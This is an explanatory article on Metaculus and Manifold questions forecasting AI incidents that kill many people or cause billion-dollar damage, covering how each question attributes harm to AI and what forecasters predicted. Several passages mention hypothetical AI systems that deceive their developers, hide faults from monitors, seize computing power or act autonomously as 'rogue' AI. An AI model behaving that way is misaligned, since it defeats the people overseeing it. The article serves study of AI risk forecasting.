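# Metaculus questions on AI incidents that cause mass deaths or large economic damage

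## What the questions ask and why they were written

Metaculus is a public website where people forecast future events. Several of its questions ask whether an artificial intelligence (AI) incident will kill a given number of people, or do a given amount of economic damage, by a fixed date. The two central questions concern events caused by an AI malfunction before 2032. One sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the other at 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, in 2021 dollars. Events of this size fall well short of a global catastrophe, but people who worry about AI are interested in them partly because a smaller disaster might persuade governments and the public that larger ones are possible.

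### How Metaculus works

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of technologies such as AI. AI is one of Metaculus' main subjects. According to the site's *FAQ*, any logged-in user can propose a question, but moderators choose which proposals to publish and edit them freely. The rules discourage questions that could give someone a motive to do harm. Questions about death should concern people in aggregate rather than individuals.

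A forecaster answers a yes-or-no question by moving a slider to a probability, and can change it until the question closes. Metaculus combines everyone's latest forecasts into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, the *n*th has a weight proportional to e^√*n*. It therefore takes about √*N* new or revised forecasts to shift the result substantially on a question with *N* forecasters, or about ten on a question with a hundred. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime (one year on a ten-year question) unless the forecaster reaffirms it. The community prediction excludes forecasts by bots unless a reader chooses to include them.

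Metaculus asks forecasters for a probability and scores their accuracy. They do not stake money, though some tournaments pay prizes to the best performers. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares in an outcome, with real or play money, and the price serves as the probability. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares forecasts on Metaculus with those on Manifold, a play-money market, and points out that traders have little reason to bet on a question that will take many years to pay out. Metaculus avoids this problem, but its forecasters must still wait for the outcome to learn their score, so their incentive to keep a distant forecast up to date is not strong either.

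Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, which means deciding its answer. They follow the written resolution criteria, even where the background text conflicts with them. Besides Yes and No, they can resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or as Annulled if the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them.

Metaculus requires that a question have a practical way to resolve No as well as Yes. It gives the example of a question on whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A news report could have established a Yes, but nobody could practically show that no such loss had happened anywhere, so the administrators voided the question. They would void such a question even if a qualifying event had occurred, because otherwise forecasters would learn to lean towards Yes on similar questions. The policy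 matters for questions about AI disasters because, although a disaster that kills hundreds of people will rarely go unnoticed, AI's part in it could.

### The questions

The 2032 pair covers any kind of event triggered by an AI malfunction. Most of the related questions cover a narrower route to harm. Users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) wrote *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country…*, which required that people widely attribute the disaster to an AI cyberattack. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs…* (2023) had no dollar figure in its title. It required a "major" attack in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, played some important part. In a question about blackouts in the United States, the attackers instead target AI systems, which causes the power failure.

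The Metaculus proposal *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously…* counts only deaths and has five separate tolls. In August 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute added questions from its own work. *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people…* (2024) is about the policy response if those deaths occur. *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* is about a loss of administrative power rather than deaths or economic damage.

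| Question (wording shortened) | Threshold | Deadline | Opened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI malfunction precipitate a disaster? (lower threshold) | 100 deaths and/or $1 billion, in 2021 dollars | Before 2032 | Drafted August 2021 | Open in October 2025 |
| Will an AI malfunction precipitate a disaster? (higher threshold) | 1,000 deaths and/or $200 billion, in 2021 dollars | Before 2032 | – | Open in October 2025 |
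| Will people widely attribute a G20 infrastructure disaster to an AI cyberattack? (17179) | More than $1 billion | Before 2025 | 23 May 2023 | Resolved No, 15 January 2025 |
| Will a major cyberattack use LLMs in an important way? (19020) | A "major" attack | Before 2025 | 28 September 2023 | Resolved No, 31 December 2024 |
| Will a cyberattack on AI systems black out part of the US? | A "significant" blackout | Before 2028 | – | Open in October 2025 |
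| Will a rogue AI, acting autonomously, cause this many deaths? (28786) | 100; 1,000; 10,000; 100,000; 1 million | Before 2050 | Not open by December 2024 | In review in December 2024 |
| If AI kills over 1 million people, will the policy response be insufficient? (27036) | More than 1 million deaths | Before 2050 | 11 August 2024 | Open; closes January 2050 |
| Will AI cause an administrative disempowerment? (27061) | Loss of administrative power | Before 2030 | August 2024 | Open |

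The "and/or" in the 2032 pair means that either enough deaths or enough damage meets the threshold. The lower threshold works out to $10 million in damage per death. A similar question on Manifold uses the same rate, according to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*. The higher threshold requires ten times as many deaths or two hundred times as much damage, which raises the rate to $200 million per death. An accident with 1,000 deaths and $10 billion in damage would meet the higher threshold on deaths alone, but one with 500 deaths and $100 billion in damage would not meet it.

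A separate and older group of questions, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), concerns catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity.

### The 2021 draft

The lower question of the 2032 pair began as a draft on LessWrong. In August 2021 a user called CharlesD asked the forum what it might look like if an AI system went wrong in the near term and hurt people in a way "consistent with or supportive of alignment being a big deal". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He asked because he was curious about what he called fire alarms, including events that would only make the wider public more aware of AI risk, and because he wanted help turning the idea into a forecasting question with a clear resolution.

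His draft used the phrase "an event precipitated by AI", which the published title replaces with the much narrower "AI malfunction". The cause needed more work because it was unclear which systems would count. One reader mentioned the crashes blamed on Boeing's MCAS flight software and asked how much AI such a system would have to contain to qualify. The published title also changes "by 2032" to "before 2032", which on Metaculus sets the deadline at the end of 31 December 2031 UTC.

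Deaths and dollars are useful measures because people can count them. Another reader suggested a subtler harm, AI systems that manipulate or addict people, with time spent on devices as a possible measure. CharlesD thought this was a different question. Screen time can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and people disagree about whether more of it is bad.

One reader objected to the purpose of the questions, saying that events like these are "at best smoke, not fire alarms". The reader quoted an essay on why artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) will never have a fire alarm. In the essay's analogy, a fire alarm not only informs people of a fire but also makes the danger common knowledge, so everyone can leave without looking foolish. Smoke under a door doesn't do this, because people can always argue about what it means. If the essay is right, people would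 also argue about what a billion-dollar AI accident meant, and the accident wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

CharlesD replied that the essay had convinced him nobody can count on a fire alarm. It had not convinced him that one was impossible, and he doubted anyone could prove that. He added that he had asked what the event might look like, and that whether it was smoke or an alarm did not matter to that question.

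This seems right as a defence of the forecasting question, since a question about 100 deaths can resolve Yes whether or not anybody draws a lesson from them. But if people can always argue over whether a disaster really shows a failure of AI, an administrator who must rule on a "malfunction" has to settle the same argument to resolve the question.

In another comment in the thread, a user expected small experiments to turn up AI systems that deceive people or acquire computing power in pursuit of other goals, although perhaps only specialists would hear of them. By the time a deceptive system did a billion dollars of damage, the user wrote, it would be "rather too late to learn our lesson". On this view, the failures that would teach us most about alignment are unlikely to be as large as the question requires, and a Yes would more probably come from a more ordinary fault.

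### Warning shots

CharlesD wrote of fire alarms, while others apply the term "warning shot" to questions of this kind. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, another LessWrong post, describes how the term is used in AI governance. Many people want more evidence before they support drastic limits on AI, partly because the harms from present systems look small beside those that some researchers expect from future ones. A warning shot is an event that could close this gap, often by causing real but less than existential harm.

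The term "warning shot" implies some optimism about how people would respond, which not everyone shares. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the writers say they would not be surprised if humanity responded minimally to even a large and fairly unambiguous warning, or responded in a way that backfired. They compare this to the COVID pandemic, which most people agree was handled badly, though they disagree about which parts. This goes further than the fire-alarm objection because it holds that the response could fail even when the warning is clear.

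In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked two groups with opposite views a version of the question whether a warning shot would make informed people more or less worried about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts referred by members of the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The eleven "skeptics" were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median probability given to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction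 or a collapse lasting at least a million years, was 25% among the concerned and 0.1% among the skeptics.

The events they considered included a pair of "escalating warning shots" by 2030. AI would first have to cause an event, or a series of related events, that killed at least 10,000 people or did at least $1 billion of damage within three days. It would then have to cause another within three years that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $10 billion of damage within three days. Harm by an AI acting on its own would count, and so would harm that people could not have done without major advances in AI, such as a terrorist attack with a much deadlier bioweapon. A fall in a company's share price would not count.

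Participants answered once in about ten minutes and again later with about an hour to think. The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers calculated the figures for a No from the participants' other answers.

| Time spent | Concerned, if Yes | Concerned, if No | Skeptics, if Yes | Skeptics, if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 minutes | 37% | 23% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
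| About 1 hour | 17% | 23% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

The skeptics' estimates moved in the same direction both times. They expected AI to do little serious harm by 2030 and society to respond well to early trouble, so two mass disasters would have proved them wrong on both points. But they gave the event only a 0.25% chance in the longer exercise. At that probability, even a thirteenfold jump adds only about 0.003 percentage points to their expected estimate, so Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the question low as a way of shifting the skeptics' views.

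After ten minutes, a Yes raised the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but after an hour, a Yes lowered it. The institute's researchers explain the lower figure mainly by suggesting that such disasters might lead AI companies, governments and the public to take the danger more seriously. Individual estimates given a Yes varied widely, with one concerned participant at 90% and another at 6%. With eleven people in the group, the median of 17% is weak evidence that warning shots would reassure people who are already worried.

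The definition may explain some of the spread. Rosenberg and colleagues summarise the question as one about AIs killing large and increasing numbers of people, but two costly computer system failures could satisfy it without any deaths. Someone who pictured such failures would have good reason to answer differently from someone who pictured a plague. Most participants also seem to have treated a Yes as evidence about what the world would be like in 2030, so their answers do not isolate the effect of the disasters themselves.

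The kind of warning shot may matter too. In a separate study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts judged extinction more than twice as likely if AI had caused an administrative disempowerment, the subject of question 27061, than if it had not, though only four to six experts answered each part. The institute later surveyed experts and superforecasters for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). That survey, held in May and June 2026, asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

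## How the questions decide that AI caused the harm

Each of these questions needs an attribution rule in its criteria to define when a harm counts as caused by AI. Such a rule is hard to write because the software, its makers, its operators and perhaps an attacker may all have contributed to the harm.

### The rule of the 2032 pair

According to a LessWrong survey of these forecasts, the two 2032 questions require the event to "involve an AI system behaving unexpectedly". The event doesn't count if someone ordered the AI to cause the disaster, or if human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI properly, caused it. This account of the rule is second-hand, and the survey quotes only the phrase above and paraphrases the rest.

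"Unexpectedly" leaves open whose expectations matter. A company that runs self-driving cars expects some crashes each year, but not any particular one. An AI system that deceives its developers may surprise them but not researchers who had warned of deception. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* at least a million deaths has a similar rule but specifies whose expectations matter. The AI's actions must be "unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators".

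The condition about orders excludes harm caused by terrorists, criminals and armies whose AI does what they tell it to. If a grid operator tells an AI to cut costs and it blacks out a city, the condition doesn't exclude the case, because nobody ordered the blackout. Hacking is harder to classify. *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters* (2025) distinguishes "indigenous" disasters, which result from an internal malfunction or error, from "exogenous" ones, which result from intrusions such as cyberattacks. The 2032 pair clearly covers an internal malfunction. An attacker who feeds false data to an AI also makes it behave unexpectedly, but a human intended the harm, and it's unclear from the known wording which fact matters more.

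The negligence condition probably excludes the most incidents, because someone has usually done something wrong before an accident. *Mapping out AI Functions* cites Tesla's Autopilot, with 273 crashes since 2021, and attributes such incidents to "a confluence of factors, rather than AI technology alone". A driver who should be watching the road but isn't has failed to monitor an AI, which is almost exactly the LessWrong survey's example of negligence.

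How many disasters the negligence condition excludes depends on what it means for negligence to "cause" one. If negligence only has to contribute, the condition excludes nearly every accident. If negligence must be the whole cause, the condition excludes very little, because the AI must also have behaved unexpectedly for the incident to count. A Metaculus administrator would have to choose a standard between these two, and two careful administrators could choose differently.

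The condition may also become harder to meet over time, because as researchers publish more about how AI systems fail, it becomes easier to say that an operator should have foreseen a particular failure. The rogue-AI market on Manifold explicitly excludes incidents in which operators knew of the risks and ignored them. Under such a rule, a decade of accurate warnings would make a Yes resolution less likely, even if the disaster happened as the warnings described.

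The condition still has a good reason behind it. The person who drafted the question wanted events that bear on alignment, and a disaster that ordinary care would have prevented is weak evidence about whether careful people can control AI. The reader who brought up Boeing's flight software in the drafting thread asked for much the same distinction, between accidents where people need the AI to be trustworthy and it isn't, and accidents where the AI performs reasonably well but people were wrong to use it that way. But the two can occur together, for instance if a company cuts its monitoring staff and its AI then hides a fault from those who remain.

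### Other rules on Metaculus

dschwarz and will_aldred avoided much of this difficulty in question 17179 by asking whether people would "widely attribute" an infrastructure disaster to an AI cyberattack. An administrator could answer that from news reports without investigating the attack. The price is that a mistaken consensus would produce a Yes, and an AI attack that nobody recognised as one would produce a No. The wording also takes in misuse. An "AI cyberattack" can be one in which the AI obeys its operators perfectly, whereas the 2032 pair excludes harm that a human ordered.

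Question 19020 on Metaculus required a major cyberattack that used large language models "in some important way". This is a weaker requirement, because the AI need not cause the attack or act by itself. It might be enough that a model wrote the phishing emails that got attackers into a network. But there is no set measure of "important", and investigators who can see what a piece of malware did may still not know whether a model helped write it.

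The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and attributes it to AI if AI was the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. This includes events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year, a test that comes from law. The fine print of a Metaculus question on the same outcome uses this test too. Intent and negligence don't matter, so a terrorist's attack counts if the terrorist could not realistically have carried it out without AI. It is hard to judge what would have happened without AI. For example, if an AI writes a faulty line of code, somebody has to decide whether a human programmer would have made the same mistake.

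Another question in the report by McCaslin and colleagues has a threshold of 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage within a year, almost the same as the lower question of the 2032 pair. It counts an incident unless later analyses attribute it "entirely to human error/malice". A crash in which both the driver and the software were at fault would therefore count, although the 2032 pair might exclude it. A different question in the report defines accidental damage as damage "unintended by the groups that designed or deployed the AI systems". Read literally, this definition treats damage from a criminal's misuse of a company's chatbot as accidental.

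The institute's writers tried to make each question possible to resolve while keeping the idea behind it, but they sometimes lost part of that idea. One expert proposed a question about warning shots in which deceptive AI systems did costly damage. The finished question requires two events at least two years apart, each with at least 200 deaths or $2 billion in damage, and doesn't mention deception. It is easier to resolve, but two ordinary accidents would satisfy it.

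The institute's question about a million deaths, which appears to be the source of Metaculus question 27036, relies on a panel of experts, who must find that the people nominally in control of the AI did not intend the deaths. This excludes deliberate killing by those people but not their negligence. The question about administrative disempowerment doesn't require a malfunction. In the institute's version, it would be enough for AI systems to keep 1% of a country's people from a non-trivial part of their money for a year, even if the systems were applying a policy exactly as instructed.

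Metaculus's Ragnarök series attributes a catastrophe to AI if it results "principally from the deployment of" AI systems, so a catastrophe could still count if human error or misuse contributed to it. The proposed Metaculus question on rogue AI specifies a system "acting autonomously", which seems to exclude an AI following a terrorist's plan.

### Rules on Manifold

On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually decides how it resolves. Traders can ask the creator about difficult cases in the comments, and the answers become part of the resolution criteria.

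Oleg Eterevsky set out detailed criteria for the Manifold question on whether AI will cause an incident resulting in $1 billion of losses or 100 lost lives. The incident must follow directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output, and must be one that would not have happened otherwise. The AI must also be "sufficiently advanced", which excludes ordinary software bugs and simple speech-recognition models. Qualifying incidents would include the crash of an aircraft flown by AI, the collapse of a building designed by AI, or a military strike that the operators did not intend and would not have made by hand.

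A trader asked about a disaster in which people failed to check on the AI although their contract required it. Eterevsky called that "a clear YES" because the harm came from the unintended actions of a sufficiently general AI. But the 2032 pair of questions lists the same failure as an example of what disqualifies an event. The two questions could therefore resolve in opposite ways for the same disaster, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

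He found it harder to decide which events count when an AI follows orders. An event counts if a human merely tells an AI to cause a disaster and the AI works out how, but not if the AI serves as a research assistant to someone who keeps control of the plan. For a year with only borderline events, he would resolve the market as N/A or perhaps at 50%.

Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* is part of a series of markets created by a user called ScroogeMcDuck. AI must be the main cause of the deaths, and must have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. Correctly following the orders of an authorised human doesn't count. This rule judges the AI much as one would judge an employee, so it is better suited to a system that makes decisions than to one that fails because of a broken part, which has arguably shown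 no judgement. The rule doesn't require the AI's behaviour to be surprising, so a predictably reckless AI would still qualify.

A trader asked ScroogeMcDuck, who created the markets, whether a pandemic would count as an AI disaster if a laboratory started it after using AI to design a bioweapon. ScroogeMcDuck had not decided. A clear blunder by the staff or a poor safety record at the laboratory would count against this, while a large contribution by the AI to how easily the disease spread and how many people it killed would count in favour. In *The curve of AI death*, a LessWrong post about the markets, ScroogeMcDuck calls it "shameful for a market maker to have big ambiguities" and considers synthetic plagues a massive risk, so the undecided case is one the creator thinks might happen.

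The MIT AI Risk Initiative's Manifold market, *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, depends on public blame. An official report must name a deployed AI system as a primary cause, or a major news organisation must credibly report such a finding. This resembles "widely attributed", but one such report is enough. Misuse counts, and people may share responsibility as long as the cause is not solely human error. The AI must also have been directly involved in operations, for example by steering a weapon or telling staff that it was safe to proceed.

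Two further markets, both on Manifold, have different rules on fault. *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* excluded errors by operators, pilots, drivers and users but included misuse, and required direct attribution to the AI or its misuse. One commenter objected that under these rules there was "No way this is going to resolve yes for anything". In *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, based on a question by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, the suggested test for the primary cause is who is legally or morally at fault. Courts hold people and companies liable rather than software, so the AI would seldom be the primary cause under the legal version of this test.

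Leo Gao's Manifold market *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* has no threshold of harm. It requires a single event to lead several major AI organisations to put sharply more effort into alignment. The number of organisations required is "more than 2" in one part of the criteria and "at least two" in another. The event could be a catastrophe or a convincing demonstration that a dangerous failure is possible. The difficulty here is showing that the event changed the organisations' behaviour. When a commenter suggested OpenAI's eight-month wait before releasing GPT-4, the reply was that the wait continued a gradual trend and no single event had prompted it.

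### Damage, and one event or many

Unlike the 2032 pair, Eterevsky's Manifold market adds deaths and damage together, counting each death as $10 million. An accident with 60 deaths and $400 million in damage would total $1 billion in his market, but would meet neither the death nor the damage requirement of the pair's lower threshold.

Financial losses cause more disagreement. In January 2025, technology shares fell after the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a cheap and capable AI model. A LessWrong reader put the loss at about $1 trillion and asked whether it would count as an AI disaster. That is five times the damage required by the question with the higher threshold in the 2032 pair. The survey's writer replied that all but two of the questions it compared explicitly excluded such a loss, and that the creators of those two, both on Manifold, probably meant something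 more direct. The 2032 pair would exclude it because nothing malfunctioned.

The questions might differ on whether to count a market crash caused by a malfunctioning AI trading system. Eterevsky excludes temporary crashes like the "flash crash" of 2010, in which one trader's loss is another's gain. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which has AI-drafted criteria, explicitly includes economic harm from market disruptions, so it might count such a crash.

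It matters just as much whether a question adds small harms together. A commenter on another Manifold market asked whether it would count if AI medical assistants made errors that killed more than 100 people over months or years, or whether the AI had to "blow up an office building". Eterevsky says only a single event counts in his own market. ScroogeMcDuck adds up deaths over time if they come from the same AI problem, such as a glitch that kills people for several months. The rogue-AI market on Manifold even combines incidents from different AI systems within 365 days, although its rule on fault is one of the strictest.

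The written criteria of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's market on Manifold require one incident or "a clearly linked chain of incidents". Its creator later agreed that deaths from a large fleet of self-driving cars would count once they added up to 1,000, even if the fleet was safer than human drivers. Under this generous reading of a linked chain, the market could resolve Yes because of a technology that had saved lives overall.

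### The same five cases under each rule

Boeing's MCAS, flight-control software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes that killed 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. Investigators found that Boeing and the American aviation regulator had favoured cheaper solutions, which led to a flawed design. Few people would call MCAS AI, and the reader who raised it in the drafting thread didn't either. Grounding the aircraft cost about $20 billion directly and $60 billion indirectly. Similar crashes caused by AI would pass the lower threshold of the 2032 pair but not the higher one, whether or not an administrator counted the indirect costs.

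In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The table includes a hypothetical version of this case in which an AI wrote the code and a human approved it. When a trader raised this possibility, Eterevsky was hesitant to blame the AI for code that a human had reviewed, edited and submitted. The table also includes hypothetical cases of a terrorist who builds a bomb with a chatbot's help and a fleet of robotaxis whose crashes add up to a large toll over several years. It doesn't account for deadlines or the exact size of each harm. "No answer" means the known wording doesn't settle the case.

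| Rule | MCAS crashes | Outage from AI-written code | DeepSeek share-price fall | Terrorist's bomb | Robotaxi deaths over years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 pair (known second-hand) | Probably no: not AI, and human negligence | No answer: poor review may be negligence | No: no malfunction | No: a human intended it | Probably no: the title says "an event" |
| "Widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack (17179) | No | No: not an attack | No | No, but a cyberattack could count | No |
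| LLMs used "in some important way" (19020) | No | No: not an attack | No | No, but a cyberattack could count | No |
| "But for" test (Forecasting Research Institute) | Probably no: not AI | No answer: a human might have made the same error | No: concerns deaths | Yes, if very unlikely without AI | No answer: depends on the deaths human drivers would have caused |
| Not "entirely" human error or malice (same institute) | Probably no: not AI | Yes, unless analysts blame only people | No answer: "damage" has no definition | Probably no: malice | No answer: may add up within one year |
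| $1 billion or 100 lives (Eterevsky) | No: ordinary software | Probably no: a human approved it | No: share prices | Only if the AI planned it or invented a new bomb | No: single events only |
| Malicious, reckless or poor judgement (ScroogeMcDuck) | Probably no: not AI | No answer, and only deaths count | No: only deaths count | No answer | Only if one AI problem caused them |
| Official or press blame (MIT AI Risk Initiative) | Only if the reports call it AI | Only if people die and reports blame the AI | No: only deaths count | Only if the AI took part in the attack itself | Yes, if reports blame the AI |
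| Labs change course (Gao) | Only if labs react | Only if labs react | Only if labs turn to alignment | Only if labs react | No: gradual harm |

The 2032 pair and the rogue-AI market have the strictest rules on cause, because they exclude harm that people intend and much of the harm that people carelessly allow. Eterevsky's rules are strict about the kind of AI and about requiring a single event, but lenient about negligence. The institute's "entirely" rule is among the loosest, since the AI need only share the blame. Under Question 19020, the AI's role can be even smaller, but the question applies only to cyberattacks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's market requires a published finding, which makes it harder to satisfy, but it counts misuse and accumulated deaths that many of the others exclude.

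The strict criteria of the 2032 pair affect events that forecasters consider likely. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in mid-2026 what might cause a major AI-driven harm, participants most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The 2032 pair would exclude most cyberattacks because a person intends the damage. An infrastructure failure could qualify, but investigators would probably ask who should have been monitoring the system, and a finding of negligence could make a question resolve No instead of Yes.

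## What forecasters have predicted

In autumn 2025, the Metaculus community prediction was 80% for the lower question of the 2032 pair, with 141 forecasters, and 40% for the higher one, with 41 forecasters. These figures appear in a list of related questions on the page for dschwarz and will_aldred's cyberattack question. They are about a year old as of December 2026, and AI has changed a good deal since then.

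| Date | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | – | 25% |
| Early 2025 | 80% | 25% |
| Autumn 2025 | 80% (141 forecasters) | 40% (41 forecasters) |

The October 2024 figure comes from a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, who quoted it while estimating the risk of much larger disasters. By the √*N* rule, about six new or revised forecasts can substantially shift a question with 41 forecasters, so a few forecasts could account for the rise to 40%. Such numbers move easily. For example, a question on a cyberattack against AI systems that blacks out part of the United States before 2028 is at 11% with 45 forecasters in one Metaculus list from that autumn, and at 9% with 44 in another list.

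The lower question's 80% covers both AI incidents that kill 100 people and those that cause $1 billion in losses without any deaths. An AI fault that stopped payments at several large banks, for example, might cause such losses. The chance of 100 deaths can't be higher than 80% and is probably well below it, but the forecast alone isn't enough to work out how far below.

### Large disasters and very large ones

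Any event that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so subtracting 40% from 80% gives a 40% chance that AI causes a disaster of the lower size before 2032 but none of the higher size. The remaining 20% is the chance that nothing qualifies. In early 2025 the same subtraction gave 55%, so the later forecasts shifted 15 percentage points from large disasters to very large ones, while the overall chance of a disaster stayed the same. These differences are approximate because the two figures are medians from groups of different sizes, and subtracting one from the other need not match any forecaster's view.

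On these figures, if AI causes a disaster that meets the lower threshold before 2032, there is an even chance that it also causes one that meets the higher threshold. That seems high for ordinary accidents. The two 737 MAX crashes together killed about a third as many people as the higher threshold requires.

The estimates from Samotsvety suggest why forecasters might still expect so many very large disasters. The group gave about a 10% chance that AI directly kills more than a million people in any one of the next ten years, with individual answers from 1% to 40%. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived, and a 20% chance if it didn't. That works out at 40% overall. For someone who reasons like this, the worst disasters come from a more powerful kind of AI and are not just bigger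 accidents, so the probability falls only slowly as the death toll rises. Some of that reasoning doesn't apply to the 2032 pair, because the forecaster was also counting wars fought with AI and deliberate misuse.

### The chance per year

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare when converted to a chance per year. If the hazard rate λ is constant, the chance of at least one event in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Over the roughly 6.1 years from mid-November 2025 to the end of 2031, the lower question's 80% gives λ ≈ 0.26, or a 23% chance of a qualifying disaster each year, and the higher question's 40% gives λ ≈ 0.083, or 8% a year. The ratio of the two rates suggests that about one in three disasters that passed the lower threshold would also pass the higher one. The chance of seeing both thresholds passed by 2032 is higher than one in three because several disasters could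 happen in that time.

By the same formula, if no qualifying incident occurs between mid-November 2025 and early December 2026, the 80% forecast should fall to about 74% and the 40% forecast to about 34%, because less time remains. A forecaster who still said 80% would be implying that the annual risk had grown.

The forecast on the lower question stayed at 80% from early 2025 to mid-November, although it should have fallen to about 76% if the yearly risk was constant. Either forecasters had come to think a disaster more likely in any given year, or many of them hadn't updated their answers. On the higher question, the implied chance per year roughly doubled, from 4% to 8%, which is too large a change to be explained by forecasters not updating.

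People who expect AI to become more capable and take on more responsibility have good reason to reject the assumption of a constant hazard. Suppose the hazard was zero in November 2025 and rises in a straight line until the end of 2031. The same uneventful stretch would then lower the 80% only to 79%, and the chance of a disaster in 2031, if none had happened before then, would be about 38%. A 2026 without a disaster is therefore mild evidence against a forecast of steady danger, but almost no evidence against a forecast that most of the danger will come later.

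### Prices on Manifold

Oleg Eterevsky's market on Manifold is the closest match to the lower question. It has a separate price for each deadline, so it also shows when traders expect the first incident. The last two columns below give the chance of an incident in each year if none has happened earlier.

| By the end of | Price, July 2025 | Price, late October 2025 | That year alone, from July prices | That year alone, from October prices |
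|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 8% | 15% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% | 22% | 18% |
| 2027 | 45% | 45% | 17% | 27% |
| 2028 | 53% | 54% | 15% | 16% |
| 2029 | 55% | 62% | 4% | 17% |
| 2030 | 71% | 71% | 36% | 24% |

If the average pace of the October prices continued for another year, the market would reach about 77% by the end of 2031. That is very close to the 80% on Metaculus at about the same time. The agreement may be partly luck, because the differences in the rules affect the probability in opposite directions. Eterevsky counts failures of human oversight that the 2032 pair seems to exclude, but he also requires a fairly advanced AI.

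The prices for 2025 and 2026 fell between July and October, partly because less of 2025 was left. The price for 2030 didn't change, so traders expected an incident later than before but thought one was no less likely by the end of the decade.

The details of these prices deserve little weight, though. All six are the same in Manifold's July copy as in its April copy, although about three months had passed with no incident. The market had 70 traders in both months and 71 in October. The July prices also imply that the danger would almost disappear in 2029 and then rise ninefold in 2030. It's hard to think of a view about AI that would justify this, and most likely nobody had bothered to correct the price for 2029.

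Smaller markets have worse problems. In early 2025, ScroogeMcDuck's markets put the chance of at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 at 56%, but the chance of at least 1,000 at 55%, which is impossible because the second outcome includes the first. Each market had fewer than 15 traders. In December 2025, Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* put the chance of AI causing at least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage within three days by 2027 at about 15%. Its three traders had left 5% on each of the top three ranges, the highest of which starts at 100,000 deaths or $100 billion, and the equal numbers look more like a placeholder than a judgement.

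More recently, the market on whether an AI loss of control will cause over $100 million in damage during 2026 was at 22% in April 2026 and 25% in May, when it had 26 traders. With seven or eight months of the year left, 25% is equivalent to a little over a third for a full year. The lower Metaculus question requires ten times as much damage (or 100 deaths), yet it implies a 23% chance per year. If both were right and covered the same kinds of failure, more than half of the $100 million incidents would also cause a billion dollars in damage or 100 deaths. That seems too many, so either the Metaculus figure is too high, the market's price is too low, or traders think "loss of control" excludes many of the malfunctions that Metaculus forecasters have in mind.

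Metaculus and Manifold have also hosted the Forecasting Research Institute's question on an AI-caused administrative disempowerment before 2030, with nearly identical wording. In January 2025 the community prediction on Metaculus was 7.9%, with a range of 3% to 23%, from 16 forecasters. In March the price on Manifold was 34%, from five traders. By December 2025 it was still 34%, with the same five traders and the same total of 65 mana traded (mana is the site's play money, and new users get 1,000). The fourfold difference between the sites mostly shows how much a few people can move a forecast, and would be more informative if each site had a few hundred active forecasters.

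### A much lower forecast from the LEAP panel

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), its question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035.

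Multiplying these gives a rough forecast for the period the 2032 pair covers. The result is about 16% by 2031 for experts (62% × 25%) and about 18% for superforecasters (70% × 25%). The product of two medians isn't exactly the median of the forecasts each person would have given, but it should be close enough to compare with 80%. If the panel took "by 2031" to mean the start of the year, another year would add only about three points.

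| Forecast | Threshold | By the end of 2031 | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, lower question (autumn 2025) | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 80% | 23% |
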